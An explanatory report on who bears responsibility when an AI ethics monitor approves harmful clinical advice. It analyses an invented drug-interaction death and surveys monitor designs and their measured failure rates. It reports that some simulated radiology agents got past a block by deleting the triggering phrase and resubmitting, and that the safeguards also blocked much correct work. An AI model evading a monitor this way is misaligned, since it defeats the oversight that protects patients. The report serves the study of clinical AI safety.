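# Who is responsible when an automated ethics monitor approves a harmful clinical recommendation

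## The parties, the case and the meanings of responsibility

Some clinical AI systems work in pairs. One, the recommender, proposes a diagnosis, treatment or other clinical action. The other, the monitor, checks the proposal before a clinician or patient acts on it, and approves, revises or blocks it, or escalates it to a person. An ethics monitor's criteria include ethical ones, such as consent, fairness, confidentiality and avoiding harm. Its approval means only that it found no breach of the criteria its makers gave it, so the advice may still be unsafe.

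Responsibility for the harm caused when a monitor approves bad advice is still disputed. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, spoke in October 2026 of a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control clinical AI agents and take responsibility for them.

### The running case

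The following case is invented. A woman of 74 has heart failure and chronic kidney disease. She takes spironolactone, a diuretic that many heart-failure patients take for years. Her last potassium test, four months old, was normal. She contacts her hospital's clinic about pain on urination. The hospital's recommender processes her record, classifies her symptoms as a urinary infection and proposes a week of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination, with no new potassium test. An ethics monitor, which the hospital bought from a different company, approves the proposal. A physician sees the approval next to the recommendation and signs. A pharmacist fills the prescription. Five days later the woman collapses, an emergency blood sample shows a very high potassium level, and she dies.

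Spironolactone makes the kidneys retain potassium, and trimethoprim cuts the amount excreted in urine by about 40%, according to *Trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole and risk of sudden death among patients taking spironolactone* (Antoniou, Hollands and colleagues, 2015). Together, the two drugs can raise blood potassium enough to stop the heart, especially in someone whose kidneys already work poorly.

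How often this happens matters for blame. Antoniou and colleagues studied people aged 66 or over in Ontario who were taking spironolactone, comparing 328 who died suddenly within 14 days of an antibiotic prescription with living patients of the same age and sex who had also just received one. The odds of sudden death were about two and a half times as high after trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole as after amoxicillin, an antibiotic that does not interact with spironolactone. Sudden death was still rare, following 0.74% of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole courses and 0.35% of amoxicillin courses. A recommender could therefore make this mistake, and a monitor could approve it, a hundred times without a sudden death to draw attention to it.

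Antoniou and colleagues point out that even when a patient dies, doctors are unlikely to suspect the antibiotic, because most people on spironolactone have heart disease. In the running case, an emergency blood sample removes doubt about the cause, but real families will often lack such a sample.

The evidence on deaths is also weaker than the evidence on potassium. When Antoniou and colleagues matched patients more closely on their underlying risk, the estimate fell to 1.94, with a margin of error that included no effect. A cohort study of older people with urinary infections, *Trimethoprim use for urinary tract infection and risk of adverse outcomes*, found more kidney injury and more high potassium after trimethoprim than after amoxicillin, but no more deaths. That study covered older patients in general, while the woman in the running case belongs to a group at higher risk. In *Drug-Induced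 Electrolyte Disturbances in Older Adults Presenting to the Emergency Department*, Brici, Murariu and colleagues (2026) report that the extra potassium risk from trimethoprim appears larger in patients already on spironolactone. Her old test result would not have protected her either. A review of spironolactone and related drugs, *Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists in Chronic Kidney Disease*, schedules tests at one week, at four weeks and then every six months, so a four-month-old result is within the routine but cannot show the effect of a drug she had not yet taken.

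### The parties

The arrangement in the case closely resembles a real programme called ADVOCATE, which aims to put AI agents in charge of much of the routine care of heart-failure patients. ARPA-H, the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, awarded contracts for the programme in 2026. Three companies (Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc) are building the agents that deal with patients, and Stanford University is building the AI that supervises those agents. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will run the systems in their hospitals and clinics. The agents need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US.

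A monitor can come from the same organisation as the agent it checks. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every medical AI agent consult an "Ethical Reasoning Module", which could be built into the agent, stand alone, or be a service from an outside vendor. If the module is built in, the parties in the first two rows of the table below are the same company.

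| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the recommender | How the system did in testing, and on which kinds of patient the testing was thin | A rule that holds back trimethoprim for anyone on spironolactone until someone checks potassium |
| Maker of the monitor | The criteria the monitor applies and, if the company measured it, how often the monitor approves harmful advice | The criteria themselves, and whether the monitor escalates when a test is missing |
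| Hospital | Which parts of the record reach each system, and how many recommendations each physician has to sign | The decision to join the two products, the data they receive, staffing, other safety checks |
| Physician | The patient's illnesses and drugs, or where to look them up; little about how either system works | The signature, the choice of antibiotic, a blood test |
| Pharmacist | The interaction, from standard references; the spironolactone, if the same pharmacy supplies it | A call to the physician before handing over the tablets |
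| Regulator | What the makers submitted, if the products needed review at all | The conditions for putting the products on the market |
| Patient | Her symptoms and her usual tablets; probably nothing about the interaction | Very little |

The knowledge that could have saved the patient was split between the makers, who had the error rates or could have had them but never saw her, and the physician, who could not see those rates. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, give the example of a clinician who knows nothing of the data behind a diabetes system and so does not know that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

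The interaction was already known, though. The editors of a standard reference book on drug interactions told The Pharmaceutical Journal, in *Common antibiotic taken with a diuretic linked to sudden death*, that the Ontario findings were unsurprising because each drug can raise potassium by itself. Ordinary interaction software also warns of it. *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID* includes output from one such database, which warns of high potassium when a patient takes trimethoprim with certain potassium-sparing drugs, the family that includes spironolactone. A simple lookup table could therefore have stopped the prescription that the two AI systems let through.

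The hospital is in an awkward position because only it could see how all the parts worked together. It chose the products, connected them to the record, and decided whether a conventional interaction check would run alongside them and how much time the physician had. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying AI agents assign oversight only along with the time, training, authority and expertise that make intervention meaningful. A physician who has forty approved recommendations to sign before lunch has the authority and expertise to intervene, but not the time.

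The regulator was less directly involved. In a discussion of clinical AI published by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, one contributor observed that regulators review the model, whereas the risk to patients arises where a hospital uses it. A review of the recommender alone would not have covered its use with this monitor and data feed in this hospital. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) adds that the FDA has signalled looser oversight of some software that advises clinicians, which leaves more of the work of ensuring safety to developers and health systems.

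### Why the hospital wanted a monitor

The hospital had a sensible reason to buy the second system. The FDA has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools, by Stanford Medicine's count, and systems that write free text produce far more output than people can read closely. If a hospital group's systems issued 10,000 recommendations a day, spending two minutes on each would take clinicians more than 330 hours a day. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies of language models grading other systems' medical output. They describe expert review as the gold standard, but slow and expensive, and see automated grading as a way to check more output than experts can. They also warn that such a judge may fail in the same ways as the system it grades.

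Staff shortages push in the same direction. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, according to ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening*, the document that invited bids for ADVOCATE. Under ARPA-H's plan, the supervisory agent decides which outputs can go ahead and which need a clinician. The stated goal is "to get past the current paradigm" in which providers review and approve outputs before they affect the patient. The running case is milder because a physician still signs, whereas under ARPA-H's plan nobody would sign for many decisions.

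### Four senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement over medical AI comes from people answering different versions of the question. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) sort the meanings in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The four that matter most here are causal responsibility, moral responsibility, accountability and liability.

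Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to incur. Under Porter and colleagues' test, something is causally responsible if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. In the running case, the set includes the woman's kidney disease, the spironolactone, the recommender's proposal, the monitor's approval, the signature, the dispensing and the missing blood test. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the others would not have been sufficient to cause her death. The monitor and the physician were therefore both causes. The patient was also a cause, because she swallowed the tablets, though nobody would blame her for it.

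On Porter and colleagues' account, an actor is morally responsible for a result only if the actor was a cause of it, had a real choice not to be, and could have foreseen it. An AI system fails the second condition because it cannot choose to act differently, so it is a mistake (or an excuse) to talk of handing moral responsibility over to the monitor. To deserve blame, an actor must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another.

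The physician could have foreseen the danger, since it is in the reference books. Whether the physician had a real choice depends on how the hospital had arranged the working day. If the hospital's managers knew that signing had become a formality, much of the blame shifts to them. If staff at the company that made the monitor knew that the monitor did not check drug interactions, and let the hospital believe that it did, they are also partly to blame. Blame is a matter of degree, and several people can share it.

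Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which need not be a court. The actor must explain and justify its conduct and may face consequences, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. Porter and colleagues instead use the word to mean deserving blame. In Bovens's sense, a guilty actor with no forum is not accountable. The physician in the running case is accountable to the hospital's incident review, the licensing board and the family. The monitor's maker may have to explain itself only to its customer, and only as far as the contract requires.

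Records help a forum do its work. Bisson and colleagues want the ethics module to keep an auditable log of its inputs, outputs and reasoning, and the system to record who can override the AI. These records would show the family what the monitor checked and attach the physician's name to the decision.

The American Medical Association argues, in Tanner's summary, that accountability should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. That principle divides accountability in this case, because the monitor's maker and the hospital were responsible for finding its blind spots, while the physician and the pharmacist could have looked up the interaction.

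### Liability and its vocabulary

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, and it need not coincide with responsibility in any of the other senses. *What's my role? (2024)*, a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, notes that causing harm does not necessarily make a party legally responsible, and that a party can be vicariously liable without having contributed to the cause. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If the physician is an employee and was careless, the hospital owes the family compensation even if its managers did everything right. However, the physician does not escape a finding of fault, because, as Lawton and colleagues explain, the claimant must first establish the employee's wrongdoing. This is one source of the fear that clinicians will take the blame for everyone else.

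People usually seek compensation through a claim in negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. A defendant breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably careful professional in the same position. For the physician in the running case, the issue is whether a reasonably careful colleague who saw the same approval on the screen would still have looked at the drug list or ordered a potassium test.

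Under product liability, a maker is liable for harm from a defective product. Claimants often do not have to prove carelessness, but the family would still have to identify the defect and prove it. Lawton and colleagues, writing about England and Wales, consider this so difficult and costly with opaque AI that suing the clinician and the employer remains more attractive. Tanner quotes Anderson as saying that in most US states, too, the health care provider is the liable party when an AI tool is involved.

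How much a regulator will have reviewed beforehand depends on two further terms, medical device and clinical decision support. A medical device is a product, including software, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and that does not work the way a drug does. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients advice about care decisions. Only some clinical decision support counts as a medical device. ARPA-H treats an agent that manages prescription orders by itself as performing a device function, but does not treat help with nutrition or with navigating the health system as one.

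The recommender in the running case only advises, because a physician signs the final decision. Lawton and colleagues write that differences in the United Kingdom's approval process make it cheaper and quicker to bring a system to market as support for clinicians than as a diagnostic tool. A maker therefore has a commercial reason to keep a physician at the end of the process even where the physician adds little, and the family can sue that physician more easily than anyone else involved.

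## How an automated ethics monitor reaches a verdict

The physician in the running case saw that the monitor had approved the recommendation, but not how it had reached that verdict. Some monitors are language models trained on labelled examples, some apply rules that hospital staff wrote, and some rewrite text that breaks their criteria. The value of an approval depends on the monitor's design and on what the people in charge of it set it to check.

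### A trained model: LingSante MedGuard

LingSante MedGuard, which its developers presented in November 2026, is a language model that reads another system's medical answer and labels it Safe or Unsafe. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, define its task as a function with three inputs and two outputs:

(verdict, reason) = G(response, context, scope)

G is the trained model. The response is the answer under review. The context is everything else the model receives about the case, which may include the patient's question, her history, test reports and medical literature. The scope names a risk domain and the criteria that apply within it. The verdict is 0 for Safe or 1 for Unsafe, and the reason is a short text that links the verdict to facts, evidence or rules.

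MedGuard has only two labels, Safe and Unsafe. An answer is Safe only if the context supports the conclusion that it is safe under the scope. Every other answer is Unsafe, including one where missing or conflicting information leaves a material safety concern unresolved.

This rule puts the burden of proof on the recommendation, so a monitor may reject sound advice merely because it lacks information. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* describes a small general-purpose model that had a search tool but did not use it, then rejected a correct statement about nerve cells on the grounds that it had retrieved no supporting evidence.

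MedGuard's developers built seven teacher models to train it. One produced verdicts and reasons, and the other six specialized in tasks that support a verdict, such as applying a written rule, checking a calculation or finding the sentence that contains the risk. The final model learned first by imitating the teachers' answers, then from their feedback on its own answers. It doesn't need the teachers when it is in use.

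Hospital staff cannot check a list of the dangerous drug pairs MedGuard will catch. They can read its reasons for a verdict, but the model that reaches the verdict also writes the reasons and can get them wrong too.

### One prescription under three scopes

MedGuard's developers sort risks into safety, compliance and ethics. The table gives an example of each from their report and the verdict the running case would probably receive.

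| Scope | What it covers | An answer the developers label Unsafe | The running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harm or delayed care if someone acts on the answer: wrong drugs or doses, harmful combinations, wrong diagnoses, missing warnings | Exercise testing is acceptable, with monitoring, for a patient whose aortic valve is severely narrowed and causing symptoms | Unsafe: trimethoprim with spironolactone, and no recent potassium test |
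| Compliance | Breaches of law, professional rules, hospital procedures or platform policies, such as prescribing without authority | A doctor should delay a legally required report of an infectious disease until the patient consents | Safe, since a physician signs, unless a hospital procedure requires a potassium test |
| Ethics | Breaches of autonomy, dignity, fairness, informed consent or confidentiality | Undocumented immigrants' use of emergency rooms may partly reflect an "inherent tendency" | Safe: no discrimination, no disclosure of her record, no disregard of a wish she expressed |

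The response (the antibiotic prescription) and the context (the woman's record) are the same in all three rows, so the verdict changes only because the scope changes.

The safety verdict is the easiest to predict, because MedGuard's training covers this kind of error directly. The developers generated 10,000 pairs of cases from a fixed set of drug-interaction records. Both cases in a pair describe the same consultation with a patient who already takes a drug, but they propose different new prescriptions, only one of which has a recorded interaction with that drug. The interacting prescription counts as Unsafe even if the records class the interaction as minor. The interaction between trimethoprim and spironolactone is well documented, so a model with this training should label the combination Unsafe. If it missed the interaction, the old potassium result should still trigger the rule on uncertainty.

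The ethics verdict is more open to dispute. A prescription that comes with no warning of a serious danger is arguably a failure of informed consent, and a monitor that applied its criteria broadly might flag it for that reason. Many accounts of medical ethics also include a duty to avoid harm. Bisson and colleagues make that duty one of the four principles for medical AI agents, so a monitor built to their proposal might well stop the prescription. MedGuard classifies bodily harm under safety, so an ethics-only check would leave it out. A hospital cannot tell from the name "ethics monitor" whether the product checks for bodily harm.

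An agreed list of principles does not settle every verdict. Bisson and colleagues imagine a 67-year-old patient with advanced pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. An AI agent that recommends palliative care goes against the patient's wishes, while one that gives chemotherapy causes severe side effects for little benefit. A monitor has to rank autonomy against avoiding harm before it can approve either course. Either someone chose that ranking, or the model learned it from training examples without anyone deciding on it.

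Within a single scope, the verdict also depends on the written criteria. In one of the technical report's examples, a person who believes he has high cholesterol asks for atorvastatin, a prescription drug, without having seen a doctor. With no specific rule, the model labelled the case Safe and described it as a request for advice. When given a rule that prescription drugs require an examination and a physician's supervision, it labelled the same case Unsafe and cited the rule.

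The developers state explicitly that, in the interaction task, a Safe label means only that the evidence they checked contains no known interaction of the kind in question. The label does not cover the dose, the diagnosis or the patient's kidney function.

The context can also be incomplete. Suppose the hospital's data feed leaves out the woman's medication list. By the developers' definition, a safety check should then return Unsafe, because nobody can rule out an interaction without knowing what she takes. But the model would have to detect that the list was missing, which is probably harder than detecting a dangerous drug pair in the data it receives. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* acknowledges that the quality of a review depends on how complete the patient information is.

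### A rule-based gate: ClinGuard

A monitor can also consist mainly of explicit rules. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, October 2026) presents such a design for coordinating care through referrals, hospital discharges, insurers' authorizations and similar paperwork. A language model drafts each step, such as sending a patient's documents to a nursing home, but cannot carry it out. A separate component, the sentinel, checks the draft against a frozen snapshot of the patient's record and the hospital rules in force at the time.

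The sentinel applies five gates in order:

1. **Permission.** The step stays within what the agent may see and do.
2. **Evidence.** Every claim in the draft points to a source.
3. **Policy.** The prerequisites for the step are in place, and no rule forbids it.
4. **Completeness.** The draft contains everything needed to carry out the step and does not contradict itself.
5. **Accountability.** The step has a risk level, a named human owner and the sign-offs that its risk level requires.

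The monitor checks a draft in sequence and stops at the first failure. A draft that fails the evidence gate never reaches the policy gate, so a request to fix a missing source does not mean the rest of the draft is sound.

The sentinel can return four verdicts. "Approve" releases the step, "revise" returns the draft to the language model with an instruction for fixing it, "veto" blocks the step, and "escalate" sends it to a person. A forbidden step receives both "veto" and "escalate". In the worked example, the language model proposes sending a referral to a nursing home without a screening form that the rules require. The proposal fails the policy gate, and the sentinel returns "revise" with an instruction to attach the form and try again.

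Clinical judgements are harder to put into rules than checks for missing forms, so Wu and colleagues use measurable stand-ins. Their rule for an unstable circulation, for instance, is met if average blood pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, if the patient is on a drug that raises blood pressure, or if blood lactate reaches 4 mmol/L. If the record contains neither blood-pressure readings nor data on such drugs, the result is "unknown" and the case goes to the attending physician. If the only information is in free text, a small classifier may estimate the answer, but an estimate with less than 90% confidence also counts as unknown. That cutoff is a starting value for hospitals to adjust. ClinGuard is therefore predictable when it reads structured data, but less so when it interprets notes.

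ClinGuard has run on retrospective and synthetic patient records and never in live care. Its developers have implemented only the pathway for nursing-home placement, so any example in which it reviews a prescription is hypothetical. In their bench tests, no transaction reached approval, partly because the records lacked required documents. The developers do not intend ClinGuard to give clinical advice.

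On that assumption, the woman's prescription passes the permission gate, because the recommender may read her record and draft an order. It also passes the evidence gate, which checks that a source exists, because the claim that her potassium is normal points to a real laboratory result. The policy gate checks whether a four-month-old result is too old.

The prescription passes the policy gate if the hospital has no written rule about trimethoprim and spironolactone. It passes the completeness gate because it states the drug, the dose and the duration. The last gate requires a physician's signature, which a physician is waiting to give, so the verdict is "approve".

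If the hospital has a rule, the outcome depends on its wording. Under a rule requiring a potassium test within the past week, the monitor would return "revise" with an instruction to order the test. This might not protect the patient, because a test taken before the first tablet could well come back normal, and the revised order would then pass. A safer rule would forbid the combination for patients with kidney disease, or require a second test a few days into treatment. If the rule forbade the combination, the monitor would return "veto" and "escalate", and a pharmacist or physician would have to choose another drug or justify this one.

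If a rule were missing, ClinGuard would approve the same prescription for every patient in the woman's position until somebody added the rule. A pharmacist who read the hospital's rules could at least notice that none mentioned spironolactone, whereas a similar gap in MedGuard would be found only through testing or after a patient was harmed.

### A guardrail that rewrites: Google's g-AMIE

Some monitors change the text themselves. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text before a physician takes over. One AI agent asks about symptoms and history, and a second, the guardrail agent, screens each of the first agent's replies before the patient sees it.

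The guardrail agent checks for individualized medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis for this patient or a recommendation fitted to the patient's needs, such as a drug, a test, a referral or a change of habits. The interviewing agent already has instructions to avoid such advice, but the developers did not think these were enough, because worried patients press for answers and a system tuned to be helpful may give them.

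The guardrail agent uses a long prompt with the definition of advice and many examples. The developers refined the prompt on earlier conversations in which medical students had marked the advice. When the agent finds advice in a reply, it rewrites the reply, but no more than three times because the patient is waiting. Any designer who sets such a limit must decide whether the system will send a final version that still breaks the rule, replace it with a stock sentence or call a person.

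After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews and edits both, then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. Vedadi and colleagues tested this process with actors playing patients in 60 invented scenarios. Independent physicians judged that nine in ten of the g-AMIE interviews contained no individual advice.

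The guardrail enforces a division of labour between the machine and the physician, whether or not the advice is correct. It should remove "this sounds like a urinary infection" from a reply even when the patient has one. In the running case, it would have kept the system from recommending the antibiotic directly to the woman, but the recommendation could still have gone to the physician in the note, because the guardrail screens only what the patient reads during the interview.

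Rewriting also changes how the monitor can contribute to harm. MedGuard returns a label and a reason, and ClinGuard sends a faulty draft back to the model that wrote it. A guardrail that edits a reply produces part of the text itself, so it can introduce new errors. For example, it might delete a warning to seek urgent care because the warning looked like individual advice.

### Who chooses the scope, the rules and the thresholds

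MedGuard receives its scope as an input, so whoever connects it to the hospital's systems chooses that scope. This may be the vendor, a contractor or the hospital's own technical staff. The same people decide what happens after a verdict, since MedGuard's output does not itself block anything. The surrounding application accepts the answer, requests a revision or refers it to a person. The developers alone drew the line between safety and ethics and decided that even minor interactions should count as unsafe. A hospital that dislikes those decisions can supply extra rules or buy another product.

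ClinGuard gives most of these choices to the hospital and requires it to record them. Each rule has a named owner, named approvers and a set of tests. Before a rule can block anything, it must catch the cases it should, pass legitimate ones and abstain when the data are inconclusive. A named person must approve any change that would let through transactions the old version stopped.

Every action that changes something must go through the gates, and unresolved uncertainty must never lead to approval. Hospitals cannot change these requirements, but they can adjust confidence cutoffs, risk levels and the choice of reviewer, within set ranges and with a safety board's agreement.

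To set a cutoff, Wu and colleagues propose first running the system for at least a few hundred transactions without letting it act. Clinicians who did not write the rules then judge a sample of the verdicts, and the owner picks a cutoff that balances false alarms against misses. If staff later override the warnings too often, the cutoff is loosened and clinicians review it again. Physicians who dismiss warnings because they are busy could therefore cause the monitor to warn them less. The clinical review is meant to prevent this, but reviewers need enough time to do it properly.

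For g-AMIE, Google's researchers chose the definition of advice, the examples and the limit of three revisions. A clinic using a system like this would be bound by these choices unless the supplier made them adjustable.

In the running case, the hospital bought its monitor from an outside company. The product may have been able to check only ethics, or it may have had a drug-safety check that the hospital had switched off to reduce alerts. The approval would look the same on the physician's screen either way. In the second situation, someone at the hospital made a decision that bears directly on the woman's death, and the physician could not have known about it. If the display had read "consent, fairness and confidentiality checked; drug interactions not checked", the physician would have known to check for drug interactions.

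### Checks before action and surveillance afterwards

Each check described so far examines a single recommendation or reply before it takes effect. Surveillance after deployment looks for patterns across past cases. It can reveal that a monitor is failing, but usually too late to help the patients whose cases formed the pattern.

ClinGuard's outcomes monitor tracks both individual transactions and slower trends. It follows each transaction for signs of trouble, such as an overdue step, a failed delivery or a cluster of vetoes, and can halt an action already under way. Over a rolling window, normally seven days, it also tracks differences between groups of patients, changes in the incoming data, and signs that staff are tiring of alerts. It cannot stop a particular action because of these trends, but it can reduce what the system may do without a person, for example by requiring human approval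 for tasks the system had been allowed to complete alone. The underlying model and rules do not change.

One of these signals concerns the monitor itself. A monitor that approves everything may be supervising an excellent agent, or it may have stopped catching errors. Wu and colleagues therefore compare its mix of verdicts with what was normal for that hospital unit during the trial period. A large departure sets off an alarm, as does a 100% approval rate when nobody has recently changed the rules.

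None of this would have detected the problem in the running case. The prescription went through on time, and a few wrong approvals among thousands would hardly change the approval rate. Deaths would also be a poor signal, because they are so rare that one hospital might wait years to see a pattern. Counting high potassium results would reveal the problem sooner, but only if the hospital had chosen to track them and its physicians ordered the tests.

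## How often monitors approve harmful recommendations, and why

Three numbers determine how much bad advice gets past a monitor: the share of recommendations that are harmful, the share of those the monitor approves (its miss rate), and the share of sound recommendations it wrongly blocks. Almost all published measurements come from simulations.

### The arithmetic of approval

In an illustrative example, a recommender issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are harmful. The monitor misses 20% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 10% of the rest. It therefore approves 10 harmful recommendations and 855 sound ones, so 1.2% of its approvals are harmful. It also blocks 135 recommendations, only 40 of which are harmful.

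In general, if p is the harmful share of recommendations, m the miss rate and b the rate of wrongful blocks, then:

share of recommendations approved = pm + (1 − p)(1 − b)

harmful share of approvals = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

A physician looking at an approval on the screen cares about the share of approvals that are harmful, but this figure can make a mediocre monitor look good. The company selling this monitor could truthfully advertise that 98.8% of approved recommendations are sound, although 95% were sound before the monitor checked them. If the recommender improved until only 5 in 1,000 recommendations were harmful, the harmful share of approvals would fall to about 0.1% with no change in the monitor.

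Now suppose the hospital adds another monitor with the same error rates, which checks everything the original one approved. If the two make their errors independently, the new monitor misses 20% of the 10 harmful approvals and 2 remain. If it tends to fail on the same cases, and misses 80% of what the original missed, 8 remain. The formula is:

harmful recommendations left = N × p × m₁ × m₂|₁

N is the number of recommendations, m₁ is the original monitor's miss rate, and m₂|₁ is the added monitor's miss rate on the harmful recommendations that the original approved. m₂|₁ equals the added monitor's ordinary miss rate only if the two monitors' errors are independent. If they are, adding the second monitor also raises the number of sound recommendations wrongly blocked from 95 to about 180.

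### How often the recommender is wrong

The most detailed evidence on the share of recommendations that are harmful comes from a benchmark called NOHARM. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, *First, do NOHARM*) built it from questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford. It has 100 cases in ten specialties, and each case has ten altered versions whose changes should not affect the advice. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, judging both the harm of taking a wrong action and the harm of omitting a right one.

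The 2026 version of the study covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test or a follow-up visit.

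These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary care. The cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions were of counselling or follow-up, which a physician might arrange anyway.

The choice of recommender still matters. When the illustrative monitor checks the best of these systems, 0.7% of its approvals carry a potential for severe harm, compared with 6.8% when it checks the worst. Few monitors could make up for a hospital's choice of a poor recommender.

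### How much monitors catch

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested agents and safeguards together at the Charité hospital in Berlin. In October 2026 they had six AI agents do radiology paperwork in a simulated record system: recording who had been told about a finding, drafting material for cancer treatment meetings, and updating follow-up recommendations. They used 48 invented cases and made another version of 43 of them that included a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body.

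Each agent worked through all 91 variants under three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 episodes. At the lowest level, the system checked only basics such as permissions. The middle level added 11 fixed rules, such as that a cited source must exist and be current. The highest level also had an AI checker review every entry that passed the rules. An agent could revise a blocked action twice.

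With permissions only, 19.4% of episodes contained at least one high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect a patient's care. The figure was 16.7% with rules and 13.2% with rules plus the AI checker, which is still about two-thirds of the permissions-only rate. The combined reduction of 6.2 percentage points is reasonably secure (the margin of error runs from 3.0 to 9.5), but the rules alone may have had no effect. The choice of agent made a bigger difference than the safeguards. Without either safeguard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%.

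The safeguards also blocked correct work. With both in place, 404 of 595 blocks were unnecessary. This mattered little in the simulation because the agents tried again, but in a hospital many of those blocks would take up somebody's time. A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes with a justified block, sometimes because the agent deleted the phrase that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest. A monitor's log can therefore show a successful intervention in a case where a serious error remained.

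Eminovic and colleagues also replaced the AI checker, a fairly small model, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. The larger model blocked about half as many actions, but a similar share of its blocks were unnecessary, and errors did not fall. With only two agents and one run each, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

Monitors do far better on faults that their rules describe. Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard, their rule-based gate for care coordination, by planting faults in proposals built from synthetic and real patient records. The five kinds of fault included an invented policy number, outdated patient data and a half-finished task reported as complete. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in the real ones. In the synthetic set, it caught 99% to 100% of each of four kinds but only 56.5% of missing prerequisites, mainly because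 the original proposals already lacked a required document, which made it hard to attribute the alarm to the planted fault.

However, the developers derived the five kinds of fault from ClinGuard's own rules. The test shows that the rules fire when they should, but not how often something goes wrong that no rule covers. It also cannot show how many of ClinGuard's approvals would be harmful, because ClinGuard approved none of the proposals in the test.

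For MedGuard, the trained model that labels medical answers Safe or Unsafe, the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* gives F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of problems a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The test set holds equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, so random guessing would score about 50. These are the results for the largest version, averaged over the tests in each domain:

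| What MedGuard checked | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Compliance | 96.5 |
| Ethics | 94.6 |
| Safety, all six tests | 80.4 |
| Safety: drugs unsuitable for the patient's condition | 63.1 |
| Safety: drug interactions | 59.1 |

The interaction score is barely better than guessing, even though the developers trained the model on thousands of interaction cases. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, scored 57.2 on the same test, so the difficulty is not unique to MedGuard. MedGuard may do better on the well-documented pair in the running case than on the average pair, but a hospital would still be taking a serious risk by replacing its conventional interaction database with an AI monitor.

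An F1 score does not show the miss rate, because the same score can come from many misses and few false alarms or the reverse. The developers report misses and false alarms separately for one of the teacher models, which checks medical calculations. Its largest version caught 94.0% of the risky cases, and about a quarter of its alarms were false.

A maker can lower the miss rate by making the monitor more suspicious. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes an AI judge (a language model that grades another system's output) that caught all seven answers clinicians had labelled unsafe in one test. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 40%. On a separate set of 120 answers, the judge flagged 44% while clinicians considered 6.7% unsafe, a gap that few hospitals would tolerate for long.

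Training can also bias a monitor towards approval. When MedGuard's developers tried reinforcement learning on a smaller version, the model began to favour the Safe label, and its score on drug interactions fell from 57.2 to 14.6. The developers chose a different method for the final model. This kind of bias can also vary with language. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without, and found that some were biased towards reporting errors in one language and towards reporting none in another. A hospital therefore cannot assume that English-language test results hold for notes in German or Chinese.

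### Why harmful recommendations get through

Omissions are the hardest errors for an AI judge to detect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made copies of clinical notes with one known error each and measured how often a judge rated the flawed copy below the original. A judge that could not tell them apart would score 0.5. Across eight designs, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The researchers' explanation is that a missing fact leaves no text for the model to check.

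Rewording the instructions or taking votes among judges did not fix this. The model did better when it first listed the facts that belonged in the note and then looked for each one. Fox and colleagues tested two methods that work this way, and the more sensitive one still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, while raising false alarms on 6.2% of the complete ones.

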